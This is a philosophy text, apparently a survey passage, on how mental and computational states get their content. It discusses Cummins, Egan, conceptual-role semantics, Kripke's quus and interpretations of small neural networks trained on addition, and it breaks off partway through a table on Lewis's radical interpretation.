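*g*(*x*) = *y* exactly when +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

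For example, if *I* assigns the pair (2, 3) to a sequence of presses, the sequence produces a display to which *I* assigns 5. When this holds in general, the machine *instantiates* addition. Cummins compares this to London's Tower Bridge, with the physical process *g* as the lower span, addition as the upper span, and the interpretation as the towers that connect them.

Cummins thinks this is enough for the display to represent a number. The digits' appearance doesn't matter. If the buttons had the wrong labels and the display wires were crossed, we could still discover which state represents which number by looking for an *I* that makes the equation true. An archaeologist who dug up the machine would have to do the same. Cummins concludes that, in the more important sense, the machine represents numbers because it adds, not the other way round.

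It follows that intending something to represent is not enough. A programmer may write a bridge-playing program with a data structure called "K-clubs", meant to stand for the king of clubs. If the program fails completely, the structure does not represent that card in the system, whatever the programmer intended. This view is stricter than Goodman's remark suggests, because it requires the vehicle to behave in a way that matches what it represents.

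Cummins also had to exclude interpretations that make the task trivial. The adding machine shows "4" for 2 and 2 and also for 1 and 3. If it were interpreted as a multiplying machine, that display would have to stand for 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. A scheme could avoid this by calculating the product from the button presses and ignoring the display, but then the scheme would be doing the multiplication. Cummins therefore required a *direct* interpretation, which leaves the calculation to the machine. He admitted that he could not define directness, and the box that adds voltages shows how hard that would be. Reading *v* volts as 10^*v* takes some calculation, but the rule is fixed and uses the output. A person with the right scale printed on the voltmeter could read off products at a glance.

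Other strange interpretations require no calculation. If "5" stands for Richard Nixon and every other display keeps its usual meaning, the machine simulates a function that is like addition except that its value for 2 and 3 is Richard Nixon. This is the permutation argument applied to a calculator. Cummins replied that "5" doesn't track anything that happens to Nixon, and that the function is "cooked up". He conceded that he had no general account of which functions are too artificial. Lewis's ranking of properties by naturalness might supply one, but it would probably still allow several interpretations, since any machine that simulates one function also simulates others with the same structure.

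Cummins accepted this consequence. On his theory, a system represents something only relative to a function it simulates. The display "5" represents the number five relative to addition, but it may represent something else relative to another function. Asking what it represents apart from any function would be like asking which of two economies is "really" represented by a set of equations that fits both to some degree. He thought this relativity harmless because the standard explanation of how the machine adds depends only on its simulating addition, regardless of what other functions it simulates.

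### Errors relative to a scheme

If content is relative to a function, so is error. Cummins's example is Galileo, who used geometrical figures to represent the motion of bodies. The figures represented motion imperfectly, because the geometry did not match it exactly, but they were perfect representations of figures in a plane.

What a gate's output represents depends on the scheme, but a faulty output can be an error under both schemes. Suppose the gate in the table develops a fault, and its output also becomes high when only the second input is high. If high means 1, the gate should compute AND, and its output is 1 where it should be 0. If high means 0, the gate should compute OR, and its output is 0 where it should be 1. The row is an error under both schemes because both require a low voltage there. But the faulty gate's output always matches its second input, so the gate makes no error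 relative to the function "copy the second input".

This gives Cummins an unusual answer to the disjunction problem. On his theory, the state that a small fox triggered in Joan can represent "cats or small foxes" perfectly and still represent cats imperfectly.

This makes error too easy to find. A working adding machine is in error relative to a function that matches addition except that 7 plus 8 is 16. Nobody would call this a mistake, because nobody has any reason to hold the machine to that function. A calculator's designer can give us a reason to hold it to a particular function, but a brain has no designer.

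### Original and derived intentionality

If content depends on a scheme, it may seem to belong to whoever applies the scheme. The American philosopher John Searle pressed an objection of this kind against computational theories of mind. It rests on a distinction within *intentionality*, the property of being about something. As Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, explains it, marks on a page have meaning only because of conventions for using them. Their intentionality is *derived*. Mental states are supposed to have *original*, or intrinsic, intentionality, which does not depend on any convention. Searle held in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. (He later argued that even a wall runs a computer program under some description.)

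Interpretation by an observer cannot explain all content. In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, another chapter of his book, Cummins quotes Haugeland's remark that the meanings of words derive from the meanings of thoughts. If thoughts also got their contents from an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

However, content can be relative to a scheme without depending on an observer. Madrid would be south of Paris and north of Seville even if nobody had ever drawn a map. Similarly, Cummins's theory requires only that a suitable interpretation exist as a mathematical function, whether or not anyone applies it. An observer may choose which of the machine's many contents to talk about, but does not create them.

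This reply works for calculators but is less convincing for thoughts. Someone thinking about Paris does not seem to be thinking about Paris under one scheme and about a number under another. Cummins avoided the problem by limiting his theory to the kind of representation that computational explanations need. He denied that this is the same as the content of beliefs and desires, so his theory does not say what makes a belief a belief about Paris.

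### Letting the rest of the system choose the scheme

Perhaps the system itself can favour one scheme, through the parts that take in a state and act on it. Shagrir illustrates this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with a robotic arm controlled by a gate that is the mirror image of the one above: its output is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, pressure on the left or right side of the arm's grasping surface sends the gate a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm therefore moves when there is pressure on either side, and OR explains its movement. In the other set-up, pressure sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains its movement.

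Shagrir argues that because the gate is the same in both set-ups, something outside it must determine which function it computes. He thinks the contents of the voltages do this, because high voltage represents pressure in one set-up and low voltage represents it in the other. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan objects that the relevant facts are causal. Once we know how the sensors affect the gate and how the gate responds, we can explain the arm's movement without mentioning representation. She adds that a description of the gate's responses fully determines what the gate computes. Her point about explaining the movement is persuasive, but her claim about what the gate computes does not follow from it, because the same description of the gate's responses is consistent with both AND and OR.

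The wiring does not fully settle which function the gate computes either. When pressure on either side makes the arm move, the arm stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right. So if 1 stands for "no pressure" and "no movement", the gate computes AND after all. Shagrir acknowledges that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system in this way. It seems harmless in this example, though, because the sensors link high voltage to pressure, and the two descriptions give the same account of when there is pressure and when the arm moves, differing only in which condition is labelled 1.

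Cummins objected more generally to choosing the scheme by how the system uses a state. In a computer, a later process uses a state by taking it as an input, so both belong to a larger computation, which has several interpretations of its own. He argued that evolution doesn't settle the interpretation either, because natural selection responds only to physical structure and its effects. For example, we might interpret the computation of a trash-collecting robot either as tracking the objects around it or as calculating with numbers that have the same structure. The robot collects the same amount of trash on either interpretation, so selection cannot favour one over the other.

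This argument is strong against theories that consider only processing inside the system. It is weaker against consumer-based teleosemantics, which ties content to the conditions that helped the mechanisms that use a state succeed in the past. Such a theory can appeal to the fact that trash was among the causes of the robot's success and numbers were not, without supposing that selection could distinguish trash from numbers. But "small loose object" would still be a rival to "trash", since the robot presumably succeeded by picking up things that were both.

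### Egan's mathematical contents and everyday gloss

In Frances Egan's view, computational theories of the mind use two kinds of content for different purposes. *Mathematical content* consists of the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. *Cognitive content* consists of the things we would ordinarily say the mechanism represents, such as edges or the position of a hand. Egan does not look for a physical relation that selects one cognitive content.

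Her main example comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision. One mechanism in early vision receives light intensities at points in an image and computes how sharply they change from place to place. The mathematical description of this mechanism would remain true if light behaved differently, or if it were part of an ear. She also uses Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to find the movement required. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

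Egan holds that mathematical content is essential to such a mechanism, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be of a different computational kind. Its cognitive content is not essential. Calling a state a representation of an edge is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain, here seeing what is where. The theory proper also includes facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in light intensity often occur at the boundaries of objects. According to Egan, these facts and the mathematics are enough to explain why the organism succeeds.

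An imaginary case shows how the gloss can vary. Visua is a visual mechanism whose states correlate with edges on Earth. Its physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, has states that correlate with shadows and help creatures there to see. A textbook for Earth would describe the states as representing edges. A textbook for both planets might use a new word, "edgedow", that covers edges and shadows. Egan thinks that "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and that readers on Earth would prefer "edge" only because it answers their questions.

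Error also depends on the gloss. In poor light, a shadow may put the mechanism into the state that edges usually cause. We say that it has mistaken a shadow for an edge because we are interested in how the organism sees its surroundings, but the filter has computed its usual function correctly. A malfunctioning filter could also make a mathematical error, but an optical illusion does not require one.

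The AND/OR gate is a problem for the claim that mathematical content has a special status. If the gate's physical organisation does not determine whether it computes AND or OR, then choosing one looks like a gloss too, as Shagrir points out. Egan has an answer, but it weakens the sense in which mathematical content is "essential". She allowed in 2013 that theorists assign mathematical content for practical reasons, because they understand the functions well. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she says there is little point in asking whether a structure *really* represents a particular vector. The mathematics is a good way of describing the causal organisation, which is what is real. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether realism about vehicles fits comfortably with a pragmatic view of content. The device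 with three voltage ranges gives one reason for concern, since its vehicles also depend on how we group its states.

Egan replies to Searle that a computational theory *should* contain no original intentionality. The theory is meant to help explain how minds come to have content, and it could not do that if its basic parts already had content of their own. This is a good reason to keep original intentionality out of the theory, but it does not remove the threat of a regress. Egan holds that we always attribute content for some purpose, and purposes are themselves about something. If my purpose in describing a brain has its content only under a further gloss, we can ask whose purposes that gloss serves. Egan could reply that purposes are causal states like any others and have their effects whether or not anyone describes them as being about something. Searle would insist that a state that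 is not in fact about anything is not a purpose.

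## Content from a state's role among other states

On Cummins's theory, an adding machine's displays represent numbers because of how they relate to the button presses. He conceded in *Interpretational Semantics* that his view is a kind of *conceptual-role semantics*, though he reached it another way. This broader theory, also called functional-role semantics, holds that a state has its content because of its inferential and causal links to other states. It is the most direct attempt to derive content from use.

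### What a conceptual role is

*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation and, more generally, the way it interacts with other expressions to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. A word's role is its contribution to the roles of sentences. The definition covers both what an expression causes and what it would cause in other circumstances.

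In Block's example, a brain contains the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL" in its internal language. If "FELIX IS A CAT" is added, the brain tends to write down "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". If "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL" is added instead, the brain tends to write down "FELIX IS NOT A CAT" and to block "FELIX IS A CAT". The question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?" tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT". An arrow with these effects means "if … then". The description mentions only causes and effects because a theory that explains content by roles can't use content to describe the roles.

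Many of an expression's effects are irrelevant to its conceptual role. Block compares that role to the culinary role of herring, which includes how herring affect human dining but leaves out any amusement they give penguins. Similarly, two people may mean the same thing even if one takes longer to get from a premise to a conclusion.

The theory fits the way people learn some words. Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. They don't learn the words from definitions in more familiar terms, because there are none.

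### Roles that stop at the skin

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth both think "Water is greenish". Their brains go through the same steps, yet one seems to be thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors. The first is the conceptual role inside the body. The duplicates share this role, and it explains why both would jump into a pool if their clothes caught fire. The second is a relation to things outside the body, which a causal theory of reference might describe. Block calls roles that stop at the skin "short-arm". The philosopher Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor with "long-arm" roles, which extend to the objects a thinker perceives and acts on.

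Long-arm roles need some adjustment. An astronaut from Earth who splashes down in XYZ and radios "Surrounded by water" is responding to XYZ, so the message might seem true. Harman avoids this by counting only the substance the astronaut *normally* uses the word for. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, and Harman explains this by including the word's role in the minds of experts. Block objects that these additions bring in everything a theory of reference would contain, so the difference between one-factor and two-factor theories is merely verbal.

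Whichever version is right, roles inside the system are not enough to fix content. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what rules out a sentence that works in inference just as "Water is greenish" does, but whose truth condition is that 3 is prime. Block answers that conceptual-role semantics places no restriction on which roles go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the same question. That is a fair defence of the two-factor theory, but Block thereby concedes that short-arm roles alone do not determine when a sentence is true.

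### The logical words

Logical words should be the theory's best case, since "and" doesn't seem to refer to anything outside the thinker. Three inferences govern it: from A and B together to "A and B", from "A and B" to A, and from "A and B" to B. A *valuation* assigns true or false to every sentence, and it respects an inference unless it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If a valuation respects the first inference, "A and B" is true whenever A and B both are. If it respects the other two, "A and B" is false whenever either part is false. The three inferences therefore completely fix the usual truth table for "and".

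Rudolf Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that the ordinary rules of classical logic do not fix the meanings of "not" and "or". Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, give the simplest counterexample, the valuation on which every sentence is true. It preserves truth in every inference, because no conclusion is false, yet it makes both A and "not A" true.

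A different valuation creates a problem for "or". It makes a sentence true exactly when the sentence is provable by logic alone. Whatever follows from provable sentences is also provable, so every valid inference preserves truth under this valuation too.

| Sentence | Usual valuation, on a rainy day | Every sentence true | Only provable sentences true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | True | True | False |
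| It is not raining | False | True | False |
| It is raining or it is not raining | True | True | True |
| It is raining or it is raining | True | True | False |

No truth table for "or" fits the last column, where both "or" sentences have two false halves but one sentence is true and the other false.

*A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014) describes two repairs that Carnap proposed. He added rules of refutation, which mark certain sentences as false, to exclude the valuation that makes everything true. To exclude valuations like the one in the last column, he added "junctives", which in effect let an inference have several conclusions. Such an inference is good if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. We may then infer the two conclusions A and B from "A or B", which forces at least one of them to be true when "A or B" is. According to the survey *Carnap's (Categoricity)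 Problem* (2025), critics object that people do not reason this way, and that understanding "at least one of these" already requires understanding "or".

Later logicians added rules for rejecting sentences to the rules for accepting them. Anyone who accepts A must reject "not A", and anyone who rejects both A and B must reject "A or B". If it is correct to reject a sentence exactly when it is false, these rules exclude both deviant valuations. This repair suits conceptual-role semantics because Block's arrow already works partly by blocking sentences. But the roles show only that the system blocks a sentence, and we must further assume that a blocked sentence ought to be false.

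Murzi and Topey keep the ordinary rules and require more of them. One rule for "or" allows us to pass from two arguments, "A, so C" and "B, so C", to a third, "A or B, so C". They require each valuation that respects the first two arguments to respect the third. Let A be "It is raining", B "It is not raining" and C "It is snowing", and suppose that only provable sentences are true. The valuation respects the first two arguments, because their premises are false. It does not respect the third, whose premise is true and whose conclusion is false, so the requirement excludes it. The logician James Garson proved that when all the classical rules meet this standard, only the usual truth tables remain. (The proof treats the sign for a contradiction as punctuation, so that it can never be true.)

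The difficulty also depends on which logic is used. *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) proves that the inferences of intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law, allow only the standard interpretation of its connectives.

Roles can therefore fix the meanings of the logical words, provided they include more than a list of which sentences follow from which. This does not settle what "cat" refers to, since Putnam's shuffle leaves every logical word with its usual meaning.

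### Plus and quus

Arithmetic ought to be nearly as favourable as logic, since "+" has an exact rule and its meaning doesn't depend on what is in the lakes. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that even here use does not fix meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose that Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

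- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

If so, and if Ruth wants to go on using "+" as before, she should answer 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. If she still can't find one, the sceptic concludes that there is none, and so that what she meant is indeterminate rather than just underdetermined by the evidence.

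Ruth may reply that she learned a general procedure: line up the digits, add each column, and carry. But the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the procedure too. Perhaps "carry" has always meant "carry, unless one of the numbers is 57 or more". Kripke thought it "incredible and self-defeating" to conclude that nobody ever means anything, but he found no fact about the speaker that would rule this out.

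Unlike Putnam's shuffle, quus changes a truth value, since it makes "68 + 57 = 125" false. It remains a rival to plus only because Ruth's past use includes no cases where the two differ, so the natural response is to look beyond past use.

### What a person would have answered

A state's conceptual role includes what it *would* cause, and Ruth would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. A theory that identifies meaning with dispositions like this one therefore rules out quus as first defined. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) describes the three standard objections to this theory.

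One is that Ruth's dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on every pair she could add and to give 5 for the rest.

Another problem, a version of the disjunction problem, is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If Ruth regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If a theory derives what she means by "+" from her answers, it implies that she means a function whose value here is 115, and that she has answered correctly.

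The remaining objection is that if Ruth means plus, she *ought* to answer 125, whereas a disposition entails only that she *will*. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves this "ought", but nearly all accept the weaker claim that meaning determines which answers are correct. The problems of finitude and error alone make that hard to explain.

Guardo reports the philosopher Jared Warren's reply to the finitude objection. Ruth may have no disposition to answer "3,997" to 1,091 + 2,906 straight off, but she has a disposition to reach it by adding the columns one at a time. For numbers too long to finish, she still has a disposition to perform each step correctly. Warren calls the whole set of these dispositions a *composite* disposition to give the sum. Each column contains two digits from 0 to 9 and a carried 0 or 1, so there are only 200 cases to master, and they cover numbers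 of any length.

The reply works only if Ruth's dispositions to follow the column steps are the ones that count. She is also disposed to tire, to lose her place and eventually to die, and these dispositions too affect what she would say. Guardo's own objection is that the dispositionalist cannot justify privileging some dispositions over others. Choosing the ones that lead to the right sum would be circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what makes a sum right.

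Some defenders appeal to idealisation. Physicists state the law of free fall without friction, and a psychologist might similarly describe how Ruth adds when nothing interferes. This appeal has some force for tiredness, which spoils many unrelated abilities, so we can identify it as interference without mentioning addition. It has less force for a habit of forgetting to carry, which shows up only in addition. Ruth might correct that habit if someone pointed it out, but Block notes that two people who mean different functions by "+" might have all the same dispositions to correct themselves. Lewis's preference for natural properties would favour plus over quus, but this relies on something besides use.

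### A network trained on sums

With a neural network, researchers can know exactly which sums it has seen and can read the mechanism that produces its answers. Suppose that the training sums are all those with two whole numbers from 0 to 56, of which there are 3,249. Here are two small networks that get every one of them right:

- First network: *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂
- Second network: *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 10 × max(0, *x*₁ − 56)

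The second has an extra unit that stays at zero until the first input passes 56.

| Inputs | First network | Second network | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 56, 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 57, 1 | 58 | 48 | 5 |
| 68, 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 |

We can determine which network we have from its weights, but not from its training data. To that extent, the mechanism does settle which function a network computes beyond its data. What Ruth would have said about 68 + 57 is a question about her psychology, but we can work out the network's answer from its weights with a short calculation.

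However, we cannot tell from the weights whether an output is a mistake, because error is relative to a function, as it was for Cummins's adding machine. The question arises even for the first network when it runs on a real computer. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. We call this a rounding error because we built the network to add. But the rounding is as much a part of the physical mechanism as the weights are, so the mechanism alone gives us no reason to call it an error.

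Researchers have also studied mechanisms that nobody designed. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 on a small network trained on addition modulo 113, a clock arithmetic in which 112 is followed by 0, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It saw under a third of the 12,769 possible sums in training and learned to answer the rest. They found that it used a Fourier method, which turns addition into rotation. The network represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle θₐ = 2π*ka*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*. It then combines the angles for *a* and *b*, using identities such as

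cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c) over the different values of *k*. The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

This discovery explains why the network succeeds on sums that were not in its training data, which a memorised list of the training sums would not explain. But it does not extend the network's function beyond its 113 numbers. The formula assigns an angle to 200, for example, but the network learned a separate entry for each of its numbers and has none for 200. Ruth can apply her column steps to a number she has never met, whereas this network has no steps to apply. Within the network's range, a researcher can run all 12,769 sums, so the mechanism is not needed to settle what the outputs are.

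The Fourier method also does not settle which number each state represents. Suppose we relabel every number as its double, modulo 113. Then 60 + 70 = 17 becomes 7 + 27 = 34, which is also correct. Because 113 is prime, we can multiply by any number from 1 to 112, so there are 112 labellings on which the network adds correctly. We cannot use the angles to choose between them, because relabelling the numbers only changes which *k* describes each circle. The internal roles determine which state represents 0, since multiplying 0 always gives 0, but not which represents 1. We could also say that the states represent rotations, which the network combines. To learn that a certain input stands for 1, we have to look at how people use it outside the network, and so at long-arm rather than short-arm roles.

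### Whether any two thinkers share a content

Conceptual roles may also have the opposite problem of distinguishing too many contents. Block imagines that one person infers "DANGEROUS" from "TIGER" and another does not. If every inference contributes to content, the two have different concepts of a tiger. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so perhaps no two people ever think the same thing. This consequence is called *holism* about content. It threatens psychology's generalisations about what people do when they share a belief. It also makes disagreement puzzling, since someone who says that tigers are dangerous and someone who denies it would be talking about different things.

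In *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Wallis gives an example in which the differences look trivial. Bill and Bob both find an article by Wallis enlightening, but Bill thinks Wallis is a pompous know-it-all and Bob thinks he is a precocious windbag. On the strict view, they don't even share the belief that the article is enlightening.

Many defenders reply that only some inferences fix content. The obvious candidates are the *analytic* ones, which hold in virtue of meaning alone, such as the step from "TIGER" to "ANIMAL". Quine argued that no principled line separates these from the rest. Block adds that even if there were such a line, the definitional inferences would be too few to distinguish some concepts. If we drop everything that is merely probable about cats, such as that they purr, "cat" has the same remaining role as "dog". Other candidates are the inferences a thinker finds immediately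 compelling, or the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. These proposals do not depend in the same way on the distinction Quine rejected, but they work better for "and" than for "tiger", because it is hard to name even one inference that everyone who has the concept of a tiger must find compelling.

Block prefers to replace sameness of content with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, as decision theory replaces belief with degrees of belief. Two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous would then have very similar concepts, and a psychological law could apply to both. Fodor objects that similarity presupposes identity. To say that two concepts are alike because they share most of their inferences, we need to know that those inferences are the same, but they involve further concepts that also differ.

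The objection is less damaging if we can compare two people's states by something other than their inferential roles. The states might respond to the same animals or produce the same movements, and we can establish this without first matching the two people's concepts. A two-factor theorist can likewise say that both people mean tigers because both refer to tigers. In each case, though, the shared content comes from the connection to the world, and the internal roles only add to it.

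## Content from interpreting the whole system

*Interpretationist* theories hold that the words or states of a speaker or machine have whatever contents the best overall interpretation gives them. An interpretation assigns contents to all the words or states at once, and we compare interpretations by considering what the speaker or machine does in its surroundings. The theories differ over which facts count as evidence and what makes one interpretation better than another. If two interpretations tie for best, content is indeterminate wherever they conflict.

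### Quine's translator

The translator in Quine's "gavagai" story has no dictionary, knows nothing about the speaker's beliefs, and can only observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when. Quine defined a sentence's *stimulus meaning* as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than objects such as rabbits, because he took it as a scientific finding that all our information about the world comes through the senses. The one-word sentence "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as both "There's a rabbit" and "There's an undetached rabbit part", so stimulus meaning does not determine what the word "gavagai" refers to.

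Pointing doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. Quine argued that asking questions doesn't settle it either, because the translator has to assume a translation of "is the same as". Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and uses the expression she has translated that way to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" apparently means "rabbit", since the ear and the foot are different parts. But the expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part".

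| Translation of the two expressions | Ear and foot of one rabbit | Ear of one rabbit, foot of another |
|---|---|---|
| "rabbit", "is the same as" | Yes | No |
| "undetached rabbit part", "is part of the same rabbit as" | Yes | No |
| "undetached rabbit part", "is the same as" | No | No |

If the speaker answers yes in the first case and no in the second, those answers rule out only the translation that mixes the two schemes. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, states the general point that rival translation manuals each work alone, but a translator cannot alternate between them.

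Further questions force the second translator to adjust the manual again. Suppose the speaker sees a brown rabbit with one white foot and rejects "white gavagai". A white rabbit part is in view, so the translator must now take "white" to mean "part of a white rabbit" when it goes with "gavagai". The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed objections of this kind. Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that some compensating change, however odd, is always available. But a manual that needs a new exception for each test is a poor theory by ordinary scientific standards. Quine agreed that translators should prefer "rabbit", but he thought their reasons were practical and did not make the translation correct.

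Quine could also produce rival interpretations mechanically, using a *proxy function* that replaces every object with a stand-in. In Davidson's example, each place's stand-in is the area 100 miles to its south. "Rome" then refers to a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" remains true, for the same reason that Putnam's shuffle preserves truth. If causes help to fix reference, proxies are easier to reject than rabbit parts. Light from a rabbit's ear reaches the speaker's eyes whenever light from the rabbit does, but nothing 100 miles to the south affects the speaker in that way.

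### Rival translations of whole sentences

Translating a word as "rabbit" or as "rabbit part" makes the same sentences true. Quine argued further that two acceptable translations of a whole sentence could differ in truth value. Suppose that theories A and B agree about everything anyone could observe but differ about the rest. Two translators who believe A match the speaker's observation sentences with their own. One then takes the speaker to believe A while the other takes the speaker to believe B, and the speaker's behaviour fits both interpretations.

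The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that if evidence leaves translation open, that only makes linguistics like every other science. Evidence never completely settles a theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation stays open even after we have settled on a theory of nature. He also held that the physical facts fix all the other facts, so he concluded that nothing makes either of two rival translations correct.

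This answer relies on Quine's assumption that only the speaker's dispositions to behave are relevant to translation. Robert Kirk objected that Quine can't reach his conclusion without assuming both this and that these dispositions leave the translation open, and that assuming both amounts to assuming the conclusion. Bostrom also complains that Quine never specified exactly what counts as evidence. Quine allowed translators to balance the strangeness of the beliefs they attribute against the complexity of the grammar, and Bostrom thinks that considering what is psychologically plausible for a speaker can settle much of how to strike that balance. He concludes that the indeterminacy is probably not very great.

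### Charity

Davidson wanted an interpreter to find the truth conditions of every sentence in a speaker's language. For German, the interpreter's theory should imply that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. An implication of this form can be true and still give the wrong meaning. For example, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. The interpreter can reject this interpretation by noticing that, in many other sentences, speakers use "Schnee" around snow and "weiss" for white things.

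Unlike Quine's translator, Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences the speaker *holds true*, and relates them to ordinary objects and events rather than to stimulations. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Someone who holds "Es regnet" true in a downpour may mean that it is raining and believe so, or may mean that it is sunny and wrongly believe that. Knowing that the speaker holds the sentence true is therefore not enough to determine both what it means and what the speaker believes.

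Davidson's *principle of charity* fixes the belief by having the interpreter assume that the speaker is rational and mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in the speaker's place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. Both allow for error, and the interpreter should attribute a false belief if it makes the speaker's behaviour easier to understand.

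Charity therefore allows for misrepresentation, but does not always settle whether it has occurred. Davidson imagines a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The speaker may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. This is plausible if we ask only about emeralds, but more evidence would often help. If the speaker also calls grass and limes "blue", the word probably means green. If the speaker groups emeralds with sapphires, and grass with limes, a mistake about emeralds is more likely.

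### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed the interpreter to know far more. Imagine that we have all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his inner workings, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these we must "solve for the rest": his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis was not proposing a method for psychologists. He wanted to know "how do the facts determine these facts?" and he looked for the answer in principles that belong to our common-sense theory of persons:

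- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his life and evidence. This includes the errors we would have made in his place.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he generally tries to say "There's a lion" only when there is one, and expects the same of others.
- *Generativity*: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
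- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson had relied too heavily on language and too little on what people do. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour first, and then use them to interpret his words.

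Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The truth conditions of Karl's sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them, as Quine's "gavagai" example shows. And when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the principles, so nothing could count as proof of this worst kind of indeterminacy. Lewis called this view a credo, and it expresses his confidence but is not an argument.

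In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis corrected the theory in a way that helps it account for error. He considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 contains the number 6099241494. A defective 58C can enter that state, but the state then has the wrong effects. If we considered only this machine, we would have no reason to read the state as that number. Lewis holds that the state still means what it means in other 58Cs, because the best interpretation is the one that works best for the whole kind. We can then identify a machine's faults as departures from what is normal for its kind, without consulting its designer. A fault that every 58C shared would need some other explanation, perhaps that the simplest scheme for reading the machines counts it as an error. Lewis also accepts that when it is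 unclear what kind a system belongs to, its contents may be indeterminate for that reason too.

### Trading belief against desire

Lewis spelled out rationalization in terms of *expected utility*, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes to the person choosing, weighted by how probable that person thinks they are. Karl, the person being interpreted, should choose an option with the highest expected utility. Many different combinations of beliefs and desires would make Karl's choices meet this standard.

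Suppose Karl can go for a walk with an umbrella, go without one or stay at home, and that his choice has no effect on the weather. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities for rain and dry weather, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the utilities of an option in each. Its expected utility is *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂. Here are two interpretations of Karl:

| Option | A: rain (0.5) | A: dry (0.5) | B: rain (0.2) | B: dry (0.8) | Expected utility on both |
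|---|---|---|---|---|---|
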